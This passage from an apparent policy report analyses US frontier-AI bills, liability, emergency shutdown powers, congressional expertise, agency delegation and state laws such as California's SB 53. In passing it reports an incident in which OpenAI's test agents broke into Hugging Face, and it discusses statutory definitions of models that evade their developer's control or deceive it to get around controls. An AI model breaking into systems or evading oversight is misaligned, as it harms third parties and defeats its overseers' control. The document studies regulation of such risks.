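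The bill then weakens the pressure on assessors by protecting them from most lawsuits. A victim could sue an assessor only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The argument for this immunity, which is probably right, is that no one would take the job if a single missed danger could bankrupt them. A cap on damages would have solved that problem while keeping careless assessors liable.

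Government evaluators have problems too. Bank regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest American banks, and a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. Rotating AI evaluators between companies would help with this problem. CAISI, which has roughly 30 staff, would also have to hire many people whom AI companies could pay far more, and only more funding would help with that.

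Under the FRONTIER Act, an unfavorable assessment would not by itself block a release. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about the problems, and the assessor would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. Commerce could write rules on when a company must take corrective action, and an assessor who saw an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours. Trahan's November revision still contains no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues. The bill would therefore give officials an expert opinion on whether the risk is acceptable, but would not legally require it to be.

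Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any release of an advanced model. This protects the public if officials have not finished their work, because the model stays off the market, but a slow office could hold up a harmless model. OpenAI's proposal avoids this delay by setting a deadline, after which a developer may release its model even if CAISI has not finished. Khan notes that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity. As a compromise, Congress could let officials extend the deadline once if they give written reasons.

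Approval before release would also come too late for an accident like the one in July, since OpenAI had no plan to release the models involved. The SAFE draft and the FRONTIER Act both cover internal use.

### More than 50 people or $1 billion

Nearly every duty in the FRONTIER Act depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also have given help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

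The words "single incident" leave out harm that builds up across separate incidents. If criminals used a model's agents to steal $200,000 from each of 10,000 businesses in unconnected frauds, the total would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold. The word "property" may leave out other large losses. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers, and the insurer Parametrix estimated that it cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion. Much of that was lost business, which a court might not count as damage to property. The bill expressly excludes falls in share prices.

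The bill also excludes the risk from information that people can find in substantially similar form outside AI models. This exclusion fits the evidence well because uplift studies address almost the same question. Up-to-date studies could inform a decision under it. The hard cases would be models that gather scattered public facts into usable instructions, because the combined instructions may not be public even though each fact is.

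This threshold excludes ordinary software faults from the law and helps companies see where to concentrate, though like any threshold it will look arbitrary in borderline cases. The drawback, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, is that government "can see a lot, but still only act on large events".

### Stopping a dangerous model

The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce secretary an emergency power, effective on enactment, to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The first order would be provisional and last no more than 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, at which the secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. After that, the secretary could issue a final order lasting 90 days and renew it based on new findings. People who willfully broke an order could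 face up to 10 years in prison, in addition to the bill's civil penalties.

Developers could complain that courts would hear only constitutional claims during the provisional period, until a final order. The 18 days in June when the public had no access to Anthropic's Fable 5 would have fitted inside that period. In return for this limit, the secretary would normally have to give developers notice and a chance to fix the problem first, which Anthropic did not get in June.

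The word "imminent" may limit officials less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of harm. Under a literal reading, a risk can be present today even if the harm is years away. A court might well require a more urgent threat, but Congress could prevent the dispute by specifying how soon the harm must be likely to occur.

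The AI Kill Switch Act addresses whether a company can switch its system off, which an order alone does not ensure. In July, OpenAI's staff were able to start shutting down their tests, but the alert came eight days after the break-in. A kill switch is therefore of limited use without monitoring to detect when it is needed.

An order is of no use against copies that the developer does not control, and once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run it. The FRONTIER Act would extend an order to modified versions and to later models trained largely on the original's outputs, but the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. Someone in another country with no connection to the developer could keep running the model. For models with open weights, only a decision before release can provide the fourth assurance.

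A badly drafted law could leave the government with less power than it has now. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to members. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make it legally harder than it is today to prevent the release of a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and that Anthropic promised to revise the bill. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Dario Amodei had urged Congress a year earlier to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish plans to reduce risk before release. Those requirements would inform the government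 but would not give it the power to stop a release.

Members should ask the same question about the FRONTIER Act, because its emergency power would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use export law for this, as Commerce did in June. The change would help developers who want predictable rules, but it would reduce safety if the new power proves too narrow.

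### Paying for the damage

The SAFE draft is the most ambitious on compensation. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position would presumably not have to argue about how careful the developer should have been. But if a model attacked a hospital because a criminal told it to, the attack would be intended, at least by the criminal, so the hospital might have to rely on other law.

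The FRONTIER Act creates no new right to sue a developer, though it leaves generally applicable state law in place. The Risk Evaluation Act does not address compensation. A federal duty of care could help victims if Congress let them sue for a breach, but it would do little for them directly if only the Commerce secretary could enforce it.

Critics of strict liability say it would punish careful developers for accidents nobody could have foreseen, and discourage useful products. Supporters reply that somebody must bear the loss, and that the developer is better placed than a stranger to prevent it or insure against it. This reply is more convincing when the developer itself was running the model than when a customer had connected the model to badly secured systems.

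Victims would also need proof that AI caused the harm. A company usually has records of what its agents did on the internet, so investigators can often trace a break-in. They would find it much harder to show that a chatbot's advice, rather than a textbook, had enabled somebody to make a weapon. Khan treats liability for severe harm as the backstop to the rest of OpenAI's proposal and as the hardest part to specify.

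Even a successful claim may go unpaid if the damages exceed what the company can pay. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 partly solves this problem for nuclear power. It requires reactor operators to carry insurance and share the cost of a major accident, up to a total that is now about $16 billion. In return, it limits what they owe. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Risk Evaluation Act requires a developer to carry insurance.

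### One developer under each proposal

Suppose that over the past three years a company has had $8 billion in revenue and spent $12 billion on AI. It trains a model with 3×10^26 operations and wants to sell it.

The Risk Evaluation Act would cover the company from the time it took steps to start the training run, since the model exceeds 10^26 operations. The Energy Department would have 90 days from enactment to set up its program. Before releasing the model, the company would have to take part in the program and hand over what the department requested. The bill sets no starting date for the ban on release, so for up to three months the company could be required to join a program that did not yet exist. A violation would cost at least $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year, which is about 14 percent of the company's average annual revenue. The program would end after seven years unless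 Congress renewed it.

Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, the company would be a very large developer because it passes both the $5 billion and $10 billion tests. From the start, it would have to publish a report on the model by the time of release and obey any emergency order. Within about six months, it could expect to start reporting incidents and sending summaries of the risks from internal use. After a year, it would need a registration, a published framework and an auditor.

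The independent assessment would come last. The company's deadline would be one year after Commerce first licensed an organization that could take on a client. If Commerce took the full 180 days to write its rules and six more months to issue a license, that deadline would fall two years after enactment. The first report might take another six months. The bill sets no deadline for issuing a license, so a shortage of qualified applicants could postpone the assessment indefinitely.

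Hashim and colleagues explain that under the SAFE draft, the company could face emergency orders almost immediately. Most of the draft's other provisions would apply after 18 months. Government evaluators would then test each new model before the company used it internally or released it. The model would have to meet federal standards, and the secretary could block it. CAISI could also restrict how fast the company increased its models' abilities or the resources it put into developing them. The July FRONTIER Act could take a year longer than the SAFE draft's 18 months to produce its first independent assessment.

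The MONITOR Act would require the company to get officials' approval before selling the model, and an independent verification organization would take part in the evaluation. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the company could release the model unless the secretary issued an order.

The AI Kill Switch Act instead sets thresholds of more than $100 million worth of computing power and at least $500 million a year in revenue from the systems it covers. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip, 3×10^26 operations would cost roughly $400 million. The company averages about $2.7 billion a year in revenue, so it would qualify if about a fifth of that came from such systems. It would then have to maintain a working shutdown mechanism, report incidents, keep forensic records and obey a shutdown order from Homeland Security.

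The senators' talks on a duty of care stalled before they produced a bill, so the duty has no proposed start date. Such a duty would require the company to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. What counts as reasonable would depend on what other careful developers do, and the company could not be sure it had done enough until an official or a judge decided. But a general duty can start without a license, compute threshold or new testing method, so Congress could apply it to this model on the day the law took effect.

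## Whether Congress, agencies or states should hold the authority

Whichever bill Congress passes, someone will have to decide which models are dangerous and which precautions are enough. Congress could settle those questions in the statute, leave them to an agency, or let the states keep deciding for themselves. But few members know much about AI, courts have grown suspicious of agencies with wide discretion, and state governments are badly placed to supervise a global industry.

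### The office that Congress closed

Congress had its own technology advisers until 1995. It created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to tell members early about the good and bad effects of new technologies. The office produced about 750 studies and papers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, sat on its board, according to AIP's *On the Edge* (1995).

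Members wanted such an office to get independent expert advice. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska complained that committees too often took expert advice from "the very scientists who have conceived the program". The same problem arises with AI today because the witnesses who know most about frontier models usually work for the companies that build them.

A new Republican majority stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment as part of a drive to shrink the government. The office closed on September 29, 1995, with a full-time staff of 143 (Office of Technology Assessment, 1996). Its last full budget was about $22 million, or roughly $47 million in today's money. Critics had called its work slow and sometimes biased, and argued that other bodies could do it.

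The complaint about speed is the most serious one for AI. A major OTA study often took 18 months or more, and frontier developers now replace their models several times in that time. But some questions change more slowly than the models. A two-year study of how an outsider can check a developer's safety claims would have been useful in 2026 even if every model it covered was obsolete.

Congress never repealed the office's statute, so it could reopen the office just by funding it. The House voted $6 million for that in 2019, but the final spending law left the money out. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wants to bring the office back (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

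### What members have instead

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) now does most of the technology assessment for Congress. In 2019 Congress had it set up a science and technology office, which began with 49 analysts and planned to grow to 140. In April 2026 GAO's acting head listed 44 technology assessments, finished or under way, the agency had taken on since 2019 (Brown (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*). Eight have "artificial intelligence" in the title and cover subjects such as drug development, medical diagnosis and the environmental effects of generative AI. No title mentions loss of control or biological misuse.

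Congress is largely responsible for that gap. According to Brown, at least 95 percent of GAO's resources go to work that Congress requests or orders, so a committee chairman who wanted a study of loss of control could ask for one.

GAO also helps members informally. In fiscal year 2025 it gave them technical assistance more than 640 times, though about a third of those cases concerned federal spending law. Dodaro (2025), then the head of GAO, told senators that its science team had given more than 90 technical consultations. But even if Congress grants GAO's full budget request for 2027, the agency will have about 10 percent fewer staff than in late 2024. In 2025 a proposed cut put an estimated 2,200 jobs at risk and might have ended GAO's technology assessments, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*. Congress kept the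 budget flat instead.

Analysts at the Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress, explain laws and summarize research for any member who asks, often within days. But they work mainly from published sources, so they cannot tell a senator what an unreleased model can do. The Government Accountability Office has a legal right to see federal agencies' records but usually not a private company's. More analysts would help members understand the evidence they already have, but Congress needs a disclosure law or a subpoena to get evidence that companies keep private.

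Members of Congress don't need to know how to build AI to regulate it, just as they regulate medicines without being able to design them. They need enough knowledge to ask good questions and notice bad answers, and enough time to follow up. The breadth of the subject makes that hard. At one House roundtable with AI executives and academics, members asked about sexual deepfakes, models that might refuse to help the military use lethal force, and energy use, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from Representative Min's office.

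### A committee of its own

Several senators think AI needs a committee whose members work almost entirely on it. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan select committee in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Ruben Gallego of Arizona cited Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic when he asked the leaders of both parties to create one at the start of the next Congress (Senator Gallego's office, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*).

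John Hickenlooper of Colorado made the idea of a select committee on AI part of the Democrats' leadership contest. In a letter published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) on November 19, he asked Schumer and Van Hollen for their plans and suggested a committee that would complement the existing ones and have "the power and resources" to keep pace with AI. By the next day, Senate Democrats were openly debating how to move quickly, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026).

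Ted Cruz and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, both objected to Hickenlooper's proposed select committee on AI. They agree on little else about technology, but each is a senior member of a powerful standing committee, Cruz on Commerce and Wyden on Finance. A new panel would either take work from committees like theirs or have to negotiate every bill with them. Most select committees can investigate but cannot send legislation to the floor, so Hickenlooper's might spend a year learning about AI and then hand its findings to members who had not taken part in its work.

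Hickenlooper also wrote in the letter that the committee would help position "Democrats as the party Americans trust". Republicans who read that have little reason to treat the committee as a neutral source of facts, and Democrats will need some of their votes because of the Senate's 60-vote rule.

Senator Slotkin's plan for a joint committee of both chambers, like the old Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, is more ambitious. She told Popli that AI is a new technology "just like it was with nuclear power". Only the full House and Senate can pass laws, though Slotkin (2026) promised the committee "full power to pass laws and conduct oversight of the industry" in a post on December 7. The atomic energy committee came closer to that power than any other modern joint committee, because it could send the same bill to both chambers. An AI committee that could do the same would save time, because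 two sets of committees now write separate AI bills that Congress must later reconcile.

The old committee's second power may be more useful. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", so members did not have to guess what to ask. A similar rule would require CAISI to report its most worrying test results to a joint committee without being asked.

The atomic committee later became the nuclear industry's strongest champion in Congress. It had only 18 members, several of them from states with large nuclear sites. Congress took away its powers in 1977. An industry can win over a small expert committee more easily than a whole Congress, because lobbyists have fewer people to persuade and those people stay for decades. Fixed terms and members chosen from states without AI companies would reduce this danger, but the committee would lose some expertise.

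Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposes a bipartisan commission of public officials and private citizens. One precedent Baird cites is the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001. Congress created it in November 2002, it reported in July 2004, and the main law based on its work passed that December. At that pace, a commission created in January 2027 would lead to a statute in early 2029, but Baird wants some steps, such as embedding independent reviewers, taken right away. Congress previously created a commission on AI and national security, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, which reported in 2021 and concentrated on competition with China.

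Whichever body holds the authority will have to decide how much of its work to do in public. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) call Schumer's decision to hold much of the Senate's 2023 discussion in private "a consequential mistake", and they objected to it at the time. Executives and officials speak more freely without cameras, and some test results are rightly secret, but nobody else can correct a company's advice to senators if it is given in private.

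### Whether the industry writes its own rules

Representative Massie thinks money is a bigger problem than ignorance. According to Newsweek, he wrote that technology executives draft the laws meant to regulate them and set up political action committees to fund politicians, and that only a president and cabinet secretaries could break the "doom loop".

The first half of the charge is partly true. OpenAI has published a blueprint for federal rules, and Anthropic circulated a draft bill. The companies also change their positions. Sam Altman asked senators in May 2023 to license the most capable models. Two years later he told Cruz's committee that industry could be trusted to work out the right standards, while Cruz called standards a "code word for regulation" (IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*).

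Still, the companies have not written the leading bills. Roll Call reported that NetChoice, a trade group for large technology companies, objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan. But the FRONTIER Act kept yearly audits and added emergency powers.

Massie has better evidence about money. OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, nearly seven times its 2023 total, according to its public filings. Meta, which also lobbies on many other subjects, spent more than $24 million. The sums committed to elections are larger. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that prefers one national policy to separate state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million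 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

It is hard to show that such money changes votes, because donors mostly support people who already agree with them. AI companies are also on both sides of the debate. Still, a member who fears a multimillion-dollar campaign by either side may avoid the subject, which voting records would not show. People neither group of donors represents, such as small developers or supporters of a complete halt, may also find it harder to get a hearing.

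AI experts move between think tanks, developers and regulators. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reports that one of its writers has since gone to Anthropic, an adviser has gone to OpenAI, and another writer now works at the California emergency office that receives developers' incident reports. A legislator who wants an expert with no tie to a developer, a regulator or a major funder of AI safety work will have few to choose from, though these moves don't discredit the study.

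Massie's remedy would not solve the problem, because the industry also calls executive officials, and their conversations are usually less public than a committee's.

### How much Congress may hand to an agency

Members of Congress who doubt their own expertise can leave technical decisions to an agency, within limits set by the courts. Under a 1984 precedent known as *Chevron*, judges accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, though they may find the agency's view persuasive.

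Agencies kept some discretion. The Court accepted that Congress may deliberately give an agency a choice, for instance by telling it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "reasonable". A judge then checks that the agency stayed within its limits and explained its decision.

The wording of an AI bill affects how much discretion an agency has. Suppose a statute requires developers to guard against "catastrophic risk" without defining it. If the Commerce Department decided that the phrase covered mass unemployment, a court would interpret the phrase for itself and might well disagree. Now suppose the statute directs the secretary of commerce to set, by regulation, how reliably a developer's monitoring must catch a model that leaves its test environment. Commerce could then choose 99 or 99.9 percent, and a court would mainly ask whether it had good reasons.

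A separate rule limits how much discretion Congress can give an agency. The Constitution puts legislative power in Congress, so a statute must contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Court has not struck down a law for lacking one since 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it voted 6–3 to uphold a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service, even though Congress had set no cap on what the Federal Communications Commission could collect for it. The Court found it sufficient that Congress had specified whom the fund should serve and what kinds of service it should support.

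The same case supports the legality of bills that rely on private assessors. A private company calculates the charges for the phone fund, and the challengers argued that the company was exercising government power. The Court disagreed because the commission kept final authority. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed organizations would judge whether very large developers had controlled their risks, but Commerce would approve their methods and make the binding decisions. That arrangement looks safe from a similar challenge, but a bill that let a private assessor ban a model on its own authority would be much more vulnerable.

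Three justices dissented in the phone case and wanted tighter limits on Congress's power to delegate. A statute that only ordered the Commerce Department to "make AI safe" would give them an ideal test case for those limits.

### Precise text and broad text

Broad statutory text lasts longer than precise rules but gives judges more room to narrow it. Drafters who fear that will want to write precise rules, which go out of date quickly in AI.

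A dispute over benzene, a chemical that causes leukemia, shows how courts can narrow an agency's authority. The workplace safety law lets officials set standards that are "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe employment. In 1978 they cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1 because they assumed that no level was safe. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980. Four justices read the law to require proof of a "significant risk" first, although the phrase at issue did not include the word "significant". Officials did not restore the limit of 1 part per million until 1987.

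A court that read an AI statute in the same way might ask Commerce to show that a model's risk was significant before restricting the model. The justices in the benzene case suggested that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death might count as significant and a one-in-a-billion chance would not, though they did not demand scientific certainty. Nobody can yet calculate such a figure for a frontier model. Congress could avoid this problem by stating that officials may act on incomplete evidence and naming the kinds of evidence they should weigh.

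Air pollution law is a more hopeful example. The Clean Air Act tells the Environmental Protection Agency to set limits that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", an instruction the Supreme Court unanimously upheld in 2001. The agency has since tightened the ozone limit twice, from 0.08 parts per million to 0.070, without a new act of Congress. Congress should probably divide authority over AI the same way, by fixing the purpose in statute and letting an agency set the specific limits.

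The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan illustrates the problem with granting a power without clearly defining its purpose. It would have required CAISI to write rules for licensing private auditors and let it make any other rules "reasonably necessary" to administer the system. Bullock (2026), a researcher at LawAI, notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the draft did not make clear what would happen if an auditor found a developer's precautions inadequate. CAISI might have tried to order improvements under its general rulemaking power, but Bullock doubts that courts would have allowed this and wants the text to include an explicit enforcement power.

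Congress can also protect a law from delay by writing a default into the statute, such as a compute threshold that officials can raise or lower. If someone challenges a change in court, the original threshold stays in force while the case is pending. If the statute instead leaves the threshold to a future regulation, one lawsuit could keep the whole law from taking effect.

### Whether CAISI could do the work

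An agency can make little use of the legal power to write rules if it lacks the staff to write them. Most of the recent bills would rely on Commerce, whose testing center, CAISI, has roughly 30 employees and had a $15 million appropriation in June. OTA, which only wrote reports, had almost five times as many employees when Congress closed it.

The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for three years, plus fees from the auditors that CAISI licensed. If CAISI spent half of the $100 million on staff, at $400,000 each including benefits and overhead, it could employ 125 people. That would be enough to examine five or six developers closely, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

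Bullock's reason for building the agency now is much the same as the reason for standby powers. If AI becomes a serious national-security problem within a few years, the federal government will have to handle it, and it can't build a competent agency in days or even months. Some specialists will, at worst, be underused if the danger proves small.

One reason for caution is that companies now give CAISI access voluntarily and may share less with a body that can fine them. CAISI sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does not regulate anyone. The draft would have moved it out, which would at least have protected the institute's own relations with industry. A second reason is that a commerce secretary who doesn't want a program can neglect it even when Congress has funded it. Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has generally seemed skeptical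 of AI safety concerns.

The draft would also have ended CAISI's authorities after three years, according to Roll Call. An expiration date makes more sense for a rule that may prove unnecessary than for the office that is supposed to measure the risk. Good engineers may also hesitate to join an agency that could soon lose its powers.

### Three state laws

States passed AI laws while Congress was still debating. On September 29, 2025, Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53, the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI, and described it as a blueprint for others (Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*). It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents, and protect whistleblowers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that state bills moved away from liability and toward transparency after Newsom vetoed the tougher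 SB 1047 in 2024.

New York and Illinois then copied most of it. Their main additions are faster reporting, higher penalties for repeat offenders and a register of companies (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit (KPMG, *State AI Safety Laws*, 2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
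| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Company must register its owners and details | No | Yes | Yes |
| Highest fine for one violation | $1 million | $3 million if repeated | $3 million if repeated |
| Power to set detailed rules for frameworks | Very little | Some, for the state's financial regulator | None stated |

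The last row may matter most in practice. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody has yet agreed on such standards for frontier AI. Developers will choose and pay their own auditors, and Bullock expects the lenient ones to win business, with only the distant threat of a lawsuit to deter them. Illinois could fix part of this by giving a state office power to write the rules, though he doubts that any state has the expertise to run such a program well.

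### California's first year

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and its most visible results are the frameworks that every covered developer must publish. Outsiders can now compare them, which is already useful. Bullock points out that xAI complied with a framework that describes its precautions in cursory terms, although the company's founder, Elon Musk, often warns that superintelligence could end humanity. California has no realistic way to demand a better one.

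SB 53 made it possible to fine a company for breaking safety commitments that were previously voluntary. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework seemed to require. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The accusation came from outside the government, which supports the objection in ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom himself said the law "does a little, not enough".

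Incident reporting has been the bigger disappointment. State laws mostly define incidents by actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, nobody was hurt and the damage was modest, so the best-known AI incident of the year arguably did not have to be reported to California. California's law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but it exempts tests designed to bring out that behavior, and lawyers could dispute whether OpenAI's test was one.

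In the Carnegie study *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) views SB 53 favorably but argues that California still needs to improve incident reports, build up its supply of independent evaluators, and prepare for AI that can fully automate AI research. The study presents the law as a way out of the evidence dilemma, since companies disclose what they know and officials use it to design later policy. So far this is mostly a hope. The state's first public summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027, and it will leave out the companies' names.

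Two institutions that favor free markets and usually distrust new mandates have supported the law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law as a better first step than SB 1047, but warns that its value will depend on how the state carries it out. Support from these institutions suggests that transparency duties place little burden on developers, which is an argument for adopting them nationally, but also that the duties may have little effect.

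### The fight over preemption

Republican leaders tried to stop such laws before California passed one. In 2025 the House approved a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. Senators cut it to five years in a late compromise, which collapsed. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because by then the moratorium had clearly lost and even Cruz, its chief sponsor, voted to strike it. That September, preventing "burdensome" state AI rules was still one of the five pillars of his own framework, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025).

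President Trump then tried to act alone. His executive order of December 11, 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. It also asked for a bill to preempt state laws, with exceptions such as child safety. A president cannot cancel state laws by order, so the task force would have to persuade judges that each law violated the Constitution or conflicted with a federal statute, and there was no federal statute on frontier safety.

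The June 2026 draft offered states a federal safety law in exchange for three years of preemption. It would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model but left in place laws on how people use one. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws. Brad Carson, president of ARI, called the draft a "generational mistake" that would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum.

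Much of the argument was about how broadly those few words applied. Bullock thinks courts would have judged a state law by its effect rather than its label. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court held that California's ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk was in effect a rule for slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could make. By the same reasoning, a state could not have saved a rule on training AI by writing it as a rule on sales. Bullock concludes that the draft would almost certainly have displaced parts of a Texas law against building AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps several states' laws on chatbots for children. Few members of Congress would have wanted to defend displacing such laws in an election year.

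The trade would also have weakened some frontier safety rules and strengthened others. Developers would have had 15 days to report most incidents, as in California, compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois. But the federal definition of an incident did not require actual harm, so it would have covered more near misses.

Later bills dropped most of the preemption of state law. The FRONTIER Act, in July, limited it to transparency rules, and Trahan's November revision and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors would let states keep stronger laws.

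### One national rule or several

Companies' usual argument for preemption, that state laws form a patchwork, is currently weak for frontier safety. The three state laws share most of their wording, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus around published safety frameworks in other states' bills as well. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours meets all three deadlines. Different rules become a real problem only if one state requires what another forbids, or if dozens of states each require their own audit.

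A better argument for a national rule is that a frontier model is the same product in every state and a disaster would not stop at a border. Voters in Ohio have as much at stake as voters in California but no say in what California's legislature decides. Only the federal government can use classified intelligence, negotiate with China or order a nationwide shutdown. Bullock adds that federal agencies have decades of practice in writing and defending technical rules. A member of Congress can accept all of this and still want Congress to pass the national rule before it removes the state ones.

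The best case for state authority starts with the fact that states have acted and Congress has not. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls California the test bed for governing frontier models. When nobody knows which rules work, it helps to try several. By 2029 it should be possible to see whether Illinois's audits find problems that New York's reports miss, a comparison that a single federal law could not provide. State laws also protect against weak federal enforcement. If a federal act displaced them and a president chose not to enforce it, developers would in effect have no duties.

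Bullock's main concern about broad preemption is that it would block future state laws. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, and he expects them to pass stronger ones in 2027, 2028 and 2029 as the risks grow. Preemption might also lock in whatever Congress managed to agree on in 2026. Defenders of preemption can reply that a state acting out of fear might pass a very bad law, and that one in California would affect the whole country. Congress could preempt that particular law, though given its record this might take years.

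Bullock would accept a narrower form of preemption, in which a federal duty replaces only the matching state duty. Federal incident reports would replace state incident reports, for example, but state child safety laws would remain. The July FRONTIER Act does something close to this for transparency. This approach works if the federal duty is at least as strong as the one it replaces and is enforced. If members of Congress doubt either condition, a federal floor, which states may exceed, is safer because a weak federal law would leave stronger state laws in force. However, the strictest state can then still set the rule for everyone.

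If a federal law preempted state rules on the day of enactment but its own duties began a year later, developers would be subject to neither during that year. Congress could prevent this gap by keeping each state rule in force until the federal rule that replaces it takes effect.
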